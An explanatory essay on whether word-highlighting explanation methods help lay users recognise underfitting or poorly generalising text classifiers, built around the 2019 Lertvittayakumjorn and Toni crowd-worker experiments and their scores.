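# Can explanations show lay users that a model is underfitting or generalises poorly?

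## The claim that explanations expose a weak model

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into classes, such as positive and negative product reviews. It learns to do this from labelled examples, and what it has learned is usually too complicated for anyone to tell why it put a particular review in a particular class. An explanation method takes a model and one input and returns the parts of the input behind the prediction, which are words in a text or regions in a picture. One of the uses researchers have in mind for these methods is quality control by people with no training in machine learning, who would look at the marked words and see that a model had learned badly.

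Two hypothetical classifiers, A and B, both correctly label this review of a coffee grinder as positive: "Came in two days. The box had a dent, but it works perfectly." An explanation method highlights "works perfectly" for A and "the box" for B. Most readers would prefer A, with some reason, because a working grinder matters much more to the buyer's satisfaction than the box does.

It is less clear how much this preference shows, because it assumes that the marks report what each classifier used and it generalises from one review to a whole model. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) measures the second risk. In one film review, the word "memorable" contributed 0.48 to a positive prediction, on a scale that ends at 1. The paper tested whether the model gives strongly positive words a large weight in general. The rule that every word more positive than "memorable" contributes at least 0.48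 held for only 3.1% of the words it covered. To make the rule right 90% of the time, they had to let the contribution fall anywhere between -0.01 and 1, a range so wide that the rule is almost uninformative. Similarly, Classifier A may well give "works perfectly" no weight in the next review.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the explanation method LIME and reported that non-experts who used it could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a method for image networks, similarly claims that untrained users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made identical predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, proposed that good explanation methods should expose a weak model, and tested this on crowd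 workers with an underfitting review classifier.

### How a model can be weak

A weak model here means the worse of the models that a study compares, whatever the cause. Three causes are relevant, and each affects a test score differently.

A model underfits when it has learned too little from its training data, so that it performs poorly even on examples like those it trained on. *Model Selection, Underfitting, and Overfitting*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes the usual symptom as substantial error on both the training data and fresh data, with little gap between the two. A model can underfit because it is too simple for the task or because its makers stopped training it early.

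A model can also be trained on too narrow a sample. The same chapter describes a hypothetical face recognition system that is trained only on university students and then used in a nursing home. Its performance on students is weak evidence of how well it will work there.

The remaining cause is reliance on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Ribeiro and his co-authors describe a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about atheism from those about Christianity, with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of which were in the atheism class.

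Suppose a shop wants to sort reviews of everything it sells. The figures below are invented accuracies for four models it might end up with.

| Model | Its own training reviews | Held-out reviews from the same source | Reviews from the whole shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Underfitting | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| Trained on coffee grinders only | 95% | 94% | 80% |
| Relies on the words "verified buyer" | 97% | 97% | 62% |

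The underfitting model has learned "great" and "terrible" but not "stopped working after a week", so it makes mistakes everywhere. The grinder model has learned to treat "loud" as a complaint, which is wrong for speakers. For the last model, the shop collected its positive reviews from a website that adds "verified buyer" to each one, and its negative reviews from a website that doesn't. The tag perfectly separates positive from negative reviews in this data, but the model can't rely on it for reviews that don't have the tag.

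The middle column gives the ordinary test score, measured on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. It reveals underfitting at once but misses the other two faults, and the "verified buyer" model even scores highest on it. Drawing the test reviews from the whole shop exposes the narrow sample. Detecting a spurious feature requires a test set in which the feature and the label are no longer correlated. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

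Poor generalisation means clearly worse performance on new data than on the data used to build or check the model. The term therefore fits the grinder model and the "verified buyer" model, but not the underfitting one, which is about equally bad on both kinds of data. Authors don't always use the term this way. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni speak of a difference in the ability to generalise for both of their weak models, although one underfits and the other was trained on narrow topics.

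A model can rely on a spurious feature with little effect on its test score, even when the test set could in principle reveal the problem. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) took a set of film reviews and removed every negative one that contained the word "movie", so that the word became a sign of praise. The model trained on the remaining reviews scored 47.5% on test reviews with that word, no better than chance. But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews were affected. If the share in the test set is similar, the fault lowers the overall score by less than two percentage points.

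So explanations are most useful when the model is right for a bad reason. Anyone with labelled reviews can detect underfitting by counting the model's mistakes. The case for using explanations to detect it therefore depends on users having no labelled reviews. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni have this situation in mind, and it is common for lay users.

Several of the human studies report macro-F1 instead of accuracy for their models. For each class, precision (P) is the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. For example, a model that calls every review positive in a set of 90 positive and 10 negative reviews has an accuracy of 0.90. Its F1 is 0.95 on the positive class and 0 on the negative class,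 so its macro-F1 is 0.47. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, point out that a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes first, has the same name, and that the two can differ by as much as 0.5. The version above is the common definition according to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024).

### What an explanation marks

An explanation method can mark parts of an input as evidence for the predicted class or as counter-evidence against it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give an example in which their classifier narrowly labelled a lukewarm review of a kitchen utensil as positive. One method marked "comfortably in my hand" as evidence and "not what I wanted" as counter-evidence. Both look sensible, but the buyer had written that the handles didn't fit comfortably in their hand.

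An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model used, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same view.

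In the coffee grinder example, "the box" is an implausible reason. A reader who sees only the marked words cannot tell whether it is a faithful explanation of a bad model or an unfaithful explanation of a good one.

### Who counts as a lay user

A lay user has no machine-learning training but may know the subject matter. For example, a dermatologist who has never trained a model is a lay user of a skin-cancer classifier. *PatchLens* (2026) screened out anyone with experience in AI research or model development, a specialised degree, or university-level teaching in the field. Of the 61 people who remained, 52 used generative AI at least several times a week, so lay users can no longer be assumed to be unfamiliar with AI.

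The studies use three kinds of participants. Crowd workers do small paid tasks online and usually have no special knowledge of the subject or the technology. Subject experts know the domain. People with machine-learning training know how models go wrong, so they are not lay users. Some studies include more than one kind. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave product reviews to crowd workers, but gave scientific abstracts to graduates and postgraduate students in computer science, mathematics, physics and engineering, some of whom had probably trained a classifier themselves. Any difference between the two halves of their study could therefore come from the people as well as the models. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) separates the groups more clearly, with one study of experts in skin disease and another of ordinary Blackjack players.

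Readers often can't tell how much a study's participants knew about AI or the domain. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies, of which 34 reported participants' knowledge of AI and 57 their knowledge of the domain. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) ask researchers to report domain, AI and data-analysis expertise separately, partly because results in the field often contradict each other.

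It is also odd to expect lay users to spot a weak model from explanations, because this resembles work commonly assigned to experts. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a common division of purposes in which model debugging is for AI experts, model selection is for data experts, and transparency, trust, bias mitigation and privacy awareness are for novices.

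### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the claim runs like this:

1. A weak model bases its predictions on less relevant features than a good model does.
2. The explanation shows those features faithfully.
3. A lay user who looks at them sees that they are unreasonable.
4. The user therefore trusts the model less, or picks the better one.

The newsgroup classifier fits all four very well. "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and anyone can see that without training in statistics. Ribeiro and colleagues base their argument on this kind of prior knowledge of a domain, which people can use to accept or reject a prediction.

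The claim fits other cases less well. The underfitting model in the shop relies on "great" and "terrible", which are clearly relevant words. It is weak because of the phrases it has not learned, and a list of marked words might not show that they are missing. Prior knowledge also helps less with product reviews than with religion. If a classifier marks "two days" in the grinder review, a reader could reasonably accept it, since quick delivery does please people.

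The argument fails if any of its four steps fails. If each step held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 41% of cases. This also makes a failed experiment hard to interpret. When people can't pick the better model, the two models may have relied on equally sensible words, the explanations may have shown the wrong words, or the participants may have missed the difference.

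Even if users do well with explanations in an experiment, that does not prove the explanations were faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because the nicer-looking explanations come with the correct answers, but the marks would have nothing to do with how the model works.

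### Three tasks that look alike

"People can use explanations to judge a model" may refer to any of three tasks.

- **Choosing the better of two models.** The participant sees the evidence from both and picks one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, used a recent version, in which 60 people without AI expertise had to choose the best image classifiers from the explanations alone.
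- **Rejecting one bad model.** The participant sees a single model and says whether it deserves trust in the real world. Idahl and colleagues list this as a separate set-up from comparison.
- **Spotting one wrong prediction.** The participant decides whether to act on a particular output, as a doctor might after seeing which symptoms led a program to suggest flu.

Choosing between two models is probably the easiest task, because people can compare one with the other. "The box" looks bad next to "works perfectly", but might pass as a quirk if shown alone. However, the choice doesn't show whether the chosen model is any good, since one has to come out ahead even if both are terrible. Guessing would also be right half the time, so a study has to show accuracy clearly above 50%.

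Rejecting a model requires some idea of what a good model's evidence looks like, which a lay user may never have seen. Someone who distrusts every model will also reject every bad one, so researchers can distinguish that person from a good judge only if their study includes sound models.

Spotting a wrong prediction is yet another skill. Classifier B was right about the coffee grinder, so a person who caught every wrong prediction would still have accepted the classifier. Good models also make mistakes, so a user who catches one on a sarcastic review has learned very little about the model. Ribeiro and his co-authors therefore separate trust in a prediction from trust in a model, and propose showing people several representative predictions when they have to judge the model.

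The predictions that participants see can determine whether they find a model's fault. In the film-review example, a randomly drawn review has less than a 3.3% chance of containing "movie". An experimenter who knows where the fault lies can show only reviews that contain the word, and participants may then find the fault easily, but outside the laboratory nobody makes that selection for users.

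## Whether underfitting leaves visible signs in the evidence

The first two steps of the argument are that a weak model relies on less relevant features and that the explanation shows those features faithfully. Both steps concern only the model and the explanation method, so researchers can check them without asking users. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's two review classifiers are a good test case because they had the same design and differed mainly in how long they were trained.

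### The two review classifiers

Both classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small pattern detectors, called filters, along the text. Each network first replaces every word with a list of 200 numbers, its word vector. These vectors came from GloVe, a public collection computed from how often words occur near each other, and stayed fixed during training. Words with similar uses have similar vectors, so a network that learns something about "great" also learns something about "excellent".

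The network has 150 filters, 50 each for fragments of two, three and four words. Each filter scores every fragment of its length, and a pooling step keeps only each filter's highest score. A review of any length becomes 150 numbers, each from one fragment. The final layers combine these numbers into a probability for each class. A fragment that isn't the best match for any filter has no effect on the prediction.

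Both networks were trained on a set of 100,000 Amazon reviews. The good network trained for eight epochs, or passes over the training data, until its error on separate validation reviews levelled off. The weak network trained for only one epoch. On 100,000 test reviews, the good network had a macro-F1 of 0.90 and the weak one had 0.81.

For scientific abstracts, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni made the weak model differently. They trained it on as many abstracts as the good model, but took the computer science abstracts only from computational linguistics, the mathematics abstracts only from dynamical systems and the physics abstracts only from quantum physics. It scored 0.85, against 0.94 for the good model. Its mistakes also followed a clear pattern. It correctly classified only 74% of the computer science abstracts, and a quarter of the abstracts it assigned to mathematics belonged to another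 field. The underfitting review model's precision and recall were 0.81 or 0.82 for both classes, so users had no one type of mistake to look for.

### How the methods find evidence

The experiment included seven explanation methods, along with two random baselines that picked words or fragments by chance.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It makes altered copies of a review by deleting random words, 5,000 copies in this experiment, and runs the classifier on each. It then looks for a simple formula that reproduces the results by adding up one weight for each word still present. Let f(z) be the classifier's probability for copy z, g(z) the formula's estimate, and π(z) a number that is larger the closer the copy is to the original. LIME looks for the weights that minimise the sum of

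π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over all the copies, while limiting how many words can have a weight at all. Words with positive weights are evidence, and words with negative weights are counter-evidence.

LIME's formula gives each word a separate weight, so it can't represent words that matter only in combination, as when a filter responds to "not good" as a pair. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful explanation of this kind may exist when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing users the result, but participants in the 2019 experiment saw only the review, the predicted class and the highlighted words.

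Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the network's output score for the predicted class. Each unit divides the score it receives among its inputs, in proportion to how much each contributed, until the whole score is divided among the words. The words with the highest scores are the evidence.

DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it explains the difference between the outputs for the review and for a reference input. In this experiment the reference was a text whose word vectors were all zeros. If the score for "positive" is 3 on the review and 1 on the reference, the words' contributions must add up to 2.

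Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed DeepLIFT to handle a problem called saturation. Suppose one strongly positive word in a review is enough to bring a model's output to its maximum. If the review contains both "great" and "excellent", deleting either one doesn't change the output, so a method that deletes one word at a time would give neither any credit. DeepLIFT compares the review with a text that has neither word, and gives credit to both. LIME also partly avoids the problem, because some of the altered copies of the review it uses lack both words. DeepLIFT can still mislead when an output depends on the smaller of two inputs, because its simpler rule gives all the credit to one of them. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule for such cases.

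The experiment used two versions each of LRP and DeepLIFT. One version marks single words, and the other marks fragments of two to four words, scoring each fragment by adding up its words' scores.

Grad-CAM-Text, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni adapted from the image method Grad-CAM, starts from the 150 numbers left after pooling. For filter k and class j, it computes

E(j, k) = |max(∂F(j) / ∂v(k), 0)| × v(k)

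where v(k) is the filter's highest score and F(j) is the network's output for the class. The derivative is the amount by which the output would change if the filter's score rose slightly. Multiplying it by the score gives the effect of the fragment that the filter selected. Each word then receives the sum of the effects of all selected fragments that contain it, and the method marks the non-overlapping fragments whose words have the highest total. To find counter-evidence, it replaces max with min.

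Suppose one filter selects "works perfectly" with a score of 2 and a derivative of 0.3, and another selects "it works perfectly" with a score of 1.5 and a derivative of 0.2. Multiplying each score by its derivative gives effects of 0.6 and 0.3. "Works" and "perfectly" are in both fragments, so each gets 0.9, while "it" gets 0.3. The shorter fragment totals 1.8 and the longer one 2.1, so the method marks "it works perfectly". No word's effect is negative here, so an extra word cannot lower a fragment's total. The method therefore favours longer fragments, which may include filler and punctuation.

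The last method extracts decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a class. For each class, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained a tree to reproduce the network's predictions from the 150 numbers. To explain a prediction, the method follows the review down the tree and collects the fragments that pass the tests on the way. A fragment is evidence if high scores on its filter usually go with the predicted class, and counter-evidence if they usually go with another class.

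The trees only approximate the networks. On the review data, the tree and the network predicted different classes about 15% of the time for the good model and 18% for the underfitting one. In those cases, the tree explains a prediction that the network didn't make.

### The kitchen tongs

The lukewarm review of kitchen tongs from the introduction shows how much the choice of method matters. Besides the uncomfortable handles, the buyer complained that the tongs were too big and too hard at the tips. The classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.514 and "negative" 0.486. These are the three strongest pieces of evidence for "positive" according to each method:

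| Method | Evidence for "positive" |
|---|---|
| LIME | "comfortably"; "wanted"; "helps" |
| LRP, words | "are"; "not"; "6" |
| LRP, fragments | "are hard, not"; "about 6" between"; "not what I wanted" |
| Grad-CAM-Text | "comfortably in my hand"; "I wanted: These"; ". The tips open" |
| Decision trees | "imagined. The tips" (the only one) |

The methods mark some of the same words in opposite ways. LRP marks "not what I wanted" as evidence for a positive review, whereas Grad-CAM-Text marks it as evidence against one. LRP marks "not" as evidence, and LIME marks it as counter-evidence. This doesn't prove that any method is wrong, because each defines a contribution differently. But a lay user sees only highlighted words, and would get a different impression of the same model from each method.

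DeepLIFT marked exactly the same words and fragments as LRP, but this only weakly confirms either result because the two methods are closely related. Shrikumar and colleagues note that, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, the original LRP amounts to multiplying each input by its derivative and rescaling the result. They add that this product implicitly uses a reference of all zeros. DeepLIFT used the same reference in this experiment.

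The example containing "are", "not" and "6" most likely comes from the well-trained model, though a reader might take these features as signs of a badly trained one. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni don't name the model, but they list evidence and counter-evidence along with the predicted probabilities, which is the format of their separate task on uncertain predictions. That task used only the well-trained classifier, and only predictions with a confidence below 0.7.

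The review itself is another source of odd evidence. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built this dataset in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, taking the labels from buyers' star ratings. This buyer evidently gave a good rating but wrote mostly complaints, so a model that predicts the correct label has few sensible words to base it on, however well it has learned.

Even when a review contains a good reason for the prediction, an explanation method may not show it. In another example, a buyer complains that the songs listed for a hip-hop CD aren't on it, and the model predicts "negative". Grad-CAM-Text marks "n't even on the" first, which is part of the complaint. LRP's top five are "it", "bought", a full stop, "listed" and a colon. Someone who saw only the LRP marks could reasonably call the model irrational, although its prediction fits the review.

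### Whether the marks follow the model

An explanation method can reveal underfitting only if its output changes when the model improves. *COSE* (2023), which proposes a way of scoring explanation methods for images, requires the highlighted regions to change as a network trains from its first epoch to its last. But Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, cites earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues which found that some highlighting methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters. Such a method could produce much the same picture for a trained network and an untrained one, so no user could tell the two networks apart from the pictures.

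Changing the input can also shift the highlighting noticeably without changing the prediction. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found this in image networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to their input. The training usually made the highlighting sparser and more stable, but didn't eliminate these shifts. Adding a smoothing step to the network improved stability, and people rated the resulting explanations more highly.

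These results are for images and don't give an error rate for the seven methods on the review classifiers. But they show that step 2 needs its own test for each method and model, because a difference between two sets of marks could come from the method's instability rather than from the training.

### How often the two models agree

Participants in the 2019 experiment saw only reviews that both classifiers had put in the same class. Otherwise they could have judged the models by their predictions instead of their evidence. This restriction was sensible, but it removed every review on which underfitting changed the predicted class.

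Given their accuracies, the good model and the underfitting one must agree on between about 71% and 91% of reviews. The two review classes are almost equal in size, and macro-F1 is practically the same as accuracy here, so the good model is wrong on about 10% of reviews and the underfitting one on about 19%. With only two classes, the models disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. That happens on about 9% of reviews if the underfitting model makes all of the good model's mistakes, and on about 29% if they never make the same mistake.

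Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use a formula for how often two models should agree by chance if their mistakes are independent. For models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is about 75% for accuracies of 0.90 and 0.81.

| | No shared mistakes | Independent mistakes | All possible mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 71% | 72.9% | 81% |
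| Both wrong | 0% | 1.9% | 10% |
| Only the good model right | 19% | 17.1% | 9% |
| Only the underfitting model right | 10% | 8.1% | 0% |
| **Same class** | **71%** | **74.8%** | **91%** |

The true figure is probably well above 75%. Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks of quite different designs made mistakes on the same pictures far more often than expected by chance. The two review classifiers shared a design as well as a task, though one had trained for much less time than the networks in that study.

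Participants saw only reviews on which the two classifiers agree, and on those reviews the classifiers are equally accurate. The difference of nine percentage points in accuracy comes entirely from the reviews on which they disagree. Participants therefore had to find signs of poor training in cases where it had not made the prediction worse.

The selection also changed the mix of right and wrong predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 100 reviews, half of which both models had misclassified. Of all the reviews the models agree on, at most about 11% are misclassified. So participants saw explanations of the good model's wrong answers much more often than they would have in ordinary use.

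### What three fragments leave out

Participants saw at most three pieces of evidence per model. The tongs review has about 70 words, so a method that marks single words shows about 4% of it. The display also doesn't show how strong each piece is, so a model that relies almost entirely on "great" looks the same as one that gives "great" slightly more weight than twenty other words.

Participants in this task also saw no counter-evidence, which can hide what an underfitting model has failed to learn. Suppose the shop from the introduction receives this review: "Great coffee. It stopped working after a week, but the shop replaced it the same day." The shop's well-trained and underfitting models both classify this as positive, and both mark "great" as evidence. The well-trained model also counts "stopped working" against its prediction, while the underfitting model gives it no weight. The main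 difference between the models is therefore in the counter-evidence, which participants wouldn't see.

### What one epoch may already teach

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report no direct comparison of the features the two models used, so it is unclear whether the underfitting classifier relied on worse words. There is reason to suspect that it had already learned the most obvious sentiment words after one epoch.

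One reason is that the model already classified 81% of the reviews correctly after its first epoch. Guessing would get half of them right, and the good model's longer training added only nine points to the 81%. A model probably couldn't reach 81% on product reviews without using words like "great" and "terrible".

Results from simpler models also suggest this. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier that only counts words and gives each word a fixed weight. It misclassified 9.6% of the Amazon test reviews, about the same as the good network of 2019. A cruder version, which sorted words into 5,000 clusters of similar word vectors and counted the clusters, misclassified 18.4%, close to the underfitting network. The best network in the same study misclassified 4.9%. Most of the accuracy available on this task therefore comes from individual words. The comparison is loose, since these models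 learned from 3.6 million reviews instead of 100,000, and two models with the same accuracy can use different features.

Research on how networks learn also fits this picture. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that networks first learn mostly what a linear model could learn, and retain it as training continues. A linear model adds up weighted inputs, much as a reader might count good and bad words. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020) proves a related result for two-layer networks with well-behaved inputs. According to *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), networks begin even more simply, by learning how common each class is regardless of the input. On balanced reviews, that alone would give 50% accuracy, so the underfitting classifier had clearly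 learned more than that.

If this is right, the two classifiers would often mark the same obvious words and differ mainly on phrases such as "stopped working". Step 1 would then fail for many of the reviews that participants saw. But this is an inference, and it may be wrong. GloVe vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear, and "good" and "bad" often appear in the same ones. A network trained only briefly on fixed vectors may not yet separate such words cleanly, and its evidence could then look worse. Retraining both networks with the published code and comparing their strongest fragments on the same reviews would settle the question.

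### How evidence changes during training

Dhayalkar measured such changes directly in two small language models. One of the tasks was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. After each of five epochs, he scored every word in 500 fixed examples by its influence on the output. He then calculated how much the ranking of the words had changed since the previous epoch, as one minus the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. This change, which he calls drift, fell early in training and then stayed low. For one of the models, accuracy on film reviews was 90.2% when the rankings settled and never rose above 91.2%.

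The evidence settled at epoch 3 in every run, but this shows only that drift went down. The paper defines the settling point as the first epoch at which the average of two consecutive drift values is no higher than the median for the run. Five epochs give four drift values. If these fall steadily, their median is the average of the middle two, so the definition is met at epoch 3 whatever the values are.

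The timing of the largest change also matters. If drift falls from the start, the word ranking changes most between the first and second epochs, just after the point where the underfitting review classifier stopped training. That would favour step 1. However, a rank correlation includes every word, so much of the drift may come from reshuffling among words that hardly matter, while "great" stays at the top. The models in this study had also learned a lot of English before the first epoch, whereas the 2019 classifier started with only word vectors.

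Larger models show changes too. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) followed the seven-billion-parameter language model Olmo-3-7B-Think through the later stages of its training, using instructions it had failed to follow at an early point. As training corrected these failures, the influence of different parts of the prompt shifted. The shift was largest while the model was learning from example answers, and smaller during later reinforcement learning. So better training can show up in the evidence, at least on inputs chosen because the early model got them wrong. The 2019 experiment included no reviews that only the weak model got wrong.

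These studies compare saved versions of a model with each other, and even specialists need help to read the result. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026), which works on a problem from immunology, tracks how important each input feature is during training. This produces so many curves that the method has to sort them into a few groups before anyone can interpret them. A lay user usually has only the finished model, so they can't see how the evidence it relies on was changing when training stopped.

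### What the decision trees reveal

The extracted trees give a rough view of each model as a whole rather than of single predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report the number of nodes in each tree, counting both tests and end points. The last column shows the trees' macro-F1, measured against the network's predictions.

| Model | Nodes in the tree for each class | Match with the network |
|---|---|---|
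| Reviews, well trained | 5,535 (negative); 5,537 (positive) | 0.85 |
| Reviews, underfitting | 6,405 (negative); 6,369 (positive) | 0.82 |
| Abstracts, well trained | 363 (computer science); 565 (mathematics); 325 (physics) | 0.89 |
| Abstracts, narrowly trained | 107 (computer science); 263 (mathematics); 237 (physics) | 0.84 |

The two kinds of weakness had opposite effects on tree size. The underfitting model needed trees about 15% larger than the well-trained model did, and these larger trees still matched it less well. The narrowly trained model needed much smaller trees, with 71% fewer nodes for computer science. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute the smaller trees to the narrow training data, which contained fewer patterns for telling the fields apart. They don't explain the larger ones.

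The larger trees may not contradict the idea that a network learns simple things first, because a decision tree measures this kind of simplicity poorly. Each node tests one number against a threshold, so a tree needs a great many nodes to imitate a weighted sum of 150 numbers. A model that adds up many weak hints could therefore be simple in the mathematical sense and still require a huge tree. The underfitting network may also have made less clear-cut predictions for many reviews, which would make them harder to copy. With one pair of models for each dataset, the difference of 15% could also be partly chance.

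Lay users can't reliably identify a weak model by how many patterns it uses, because it may use fewer or more than a good one. The narrowly trained model had a specific gap in what it had learned, which could show up as reliance on the vocabulary of one subfield. The underfitting model, however, may have used much the same words as the good one but combined them less well, which a list of three highlighted fragments does not show.

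## A direct test with an underfitting review classifier

If both review classifiers relied mostly on the same sentiment words, lay users had little difference to notice. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked people to compare the two models' evidence. Their experiment tests all four steps of the argument at once, because participants could succeed only if the weak model used worse features, the explanation showed those features, and the participants recognised them as worse and chose accordingly.

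### The question and the scoring

Each question showed a text, the class that both models had predicted, and up to three highlighted pieces of evidence from each model. Participants either said which model was more reasonable and whether they were confident, or stated no preference.

Choosing the better model scored 1 if the worker was confident and 0.5 if unsure. Choosing the weak model scored -1 if confident and -0.5 if unsure, and "no preference" scored 0. Suppose three workers compare two models on the coffee grinder review. One confidently picks the better model, another picks it but is unsure, and the last confidently picks the weak one. Their scores are 1, 0.5 and -1, which average 0.17.

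These averages are easier to understand as shares of correct choices. If every answer is confident and a share p of them is correct, the average score is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A score of 0.07 then means 53.5% of the choices were correct, and a score of 0.24 means 62%. If everyone made a choice but nobody was confident, the same scores would mean 57% and 74%.

The score also mixes accuracy with confidence. Suppose people are right exactly half the time, but are confident about 60% of their right answers and only 40% of their wrong ones. They would score 0.05, even though they pick the better model no more often than chance.

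The experiment used 100 texts per dataset. Both models had classified half of them correctly and misclassified the other half. Testing nine methods, including the two random baselines, on each text made 900 questions per dataset. Three crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk answered each question about a review, so each method received 300 answers. Only one graduate answered each question about an abstract, so each method received 100. Across this task and two others described below, 367 people worked on the reviews and 121 on the abstracts, averaging about 22 answers each in both groups.

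### Crowd workers and the underfitting model

These are the average scores for picking the better model:

| Method | Reviews, both models right | Reviews, both wrong | All reviews | Abstracts, both models right | Abstracts, both wrong | All abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | -0.05 | -0.17 | -0.11 |
| Random fragments | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | -0.16 | -0.07 | -0.12 |
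| LIME | 0.02 | -0.06 | -0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| LRP, words | -0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | -0.01 | -0.05 | -0.03 |
| LRP, fragments | -0.04 | -0.09 | -0.07 | 0.24 | -0.01 | 0.12 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| DeepLIFT, fragments | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.22 | -0.10 | 0.06 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.07 | -0.04 | -0.01 | -0.03 |
| Decision trees | -0.02 | -0.08 | -0.05 | -0.22 | -0.03 | -0.13 |

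On the reviews, crowd workers could not pick out the underfitting model with any of the methods. Scores ranged from -0.07 to 0.07, and both random baselines scored 0.02. Grad-CAM-Text scored highest, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no statistically significant difference between it and the other methods, including the baselines. For most methods, the individual scores were spread symmetrically around zero.

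Much of the variation between methods is probably due to chance. LRP and DeepLIFT marked identical fragments in the two reviews the paper prints as examples. Yet with fragments, LRP scored -0.07 and DeepLIFT scored 0.06, which is almost the full range of the results. If the two methods also agreed on most of the other reviews, the workers were answering practically the same questions for both, and the gap of 0.13 is weak evidence that the methods differ.

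An average near zero could still hide a clear pattern. Perhaps every worker preferred the good model on half of the reviews and the weak model on the other half. The evidence would then look visibly different to people, but the difference would have nothing to do with which model was better. To check for this, one can look at how often workers gave the same answer to the same question. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement P with the agreement C expected by chance:

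κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa was 0.05 for this task, where 0 means that people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 means that they always agree. If 45% of answers favoured each model and 10% expressed no preference, two workers would agree on 41.5% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.05 would raise this only to about 44%. So the workers hardly shared any impression of the two models, mistaken or otherwise.

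Whether the predictions were right also made little difference. The scores were almost as low on the reviews that both models had classified correctly, even though evidence for a wrong prediction may look odd whichever model it comes from. The highest of these scores, 0.11 for Grad-CAM-Text, corresponds to 55.5% correct choices if everyone was confident.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that the methods cannot "apparently reveal irrational behavior of the underfitting CNN to lay human users". They assume here that the underfitting network (the CNN) behaved irrationally, but they did not measure this separately. If that network relied on the same sensible words as the good network, the workers were right to see no difference.

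### Graduates and the narrowly trained model

The results were better for the abstracts, but only in some cases. When both models were right, LRP with fragments scored 0.24 and DeepLIFT with fragments scored 0.22. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that these methods can help people identify the weak model "to some extent". The versions that mark single words scored lower, at -0.01 and 0.13.

The advantage disappeared when both models were wrong. No method scored above 0.03, and the two that had been successful scored -0.01 and -0.10. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that even a well-trained model usually has unconvincing evidence for a wrong prediction, unless it is very confident, so participants had to choose between two poor explanations. Across all the abstracts, the two methods scored only 0.12 and 0.06.

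Random marks contain no information about either model, so their true score should be zero. On the abstracts, the random baselines scored -0.11 and -0.12, presumably by chance, which is about as far below zero as LRP's 0.12 is above it. An overall score of this size from 100 answers is therefore weak evidence that a method works.

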